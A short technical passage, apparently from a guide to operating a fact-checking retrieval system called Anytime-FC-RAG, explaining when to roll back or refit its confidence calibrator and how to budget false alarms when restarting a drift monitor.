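A rollback makes sense when the problem began after an update and the old settings would still work. If the operator has stored raw confidence scores, they can apply the old calibrator and threshold to recently audited answers and compare the results with those from the current settings. Restoring old settings also limits the damage from false verdicts, provided the system stops learning from the suspect source. But a rollback can't undo a change in the world, such as a plan that no longer includes single sign-on.

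Refitting makes sense when a change has lasted and the scores still rank answers well but are consistently too high or too low. It requires one set of newly audited answers to fit the new settings and another to compare them with the current ones. The operator can keep the stricter threshold until enough audited answers have arrived. If the scores have changed but audited accuracy hasn't, the operator can leave the settings alone.

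The guarantee for Anytime-FC-RAG doesn't cover recovery after an alarm, so the operator needs to start a new monitor with its own share of the false-alarm budget. If the first monitor had 2.5% and the second gets 1.25%, the second should raise an alarm only when the gambler's wealth reaches 80.
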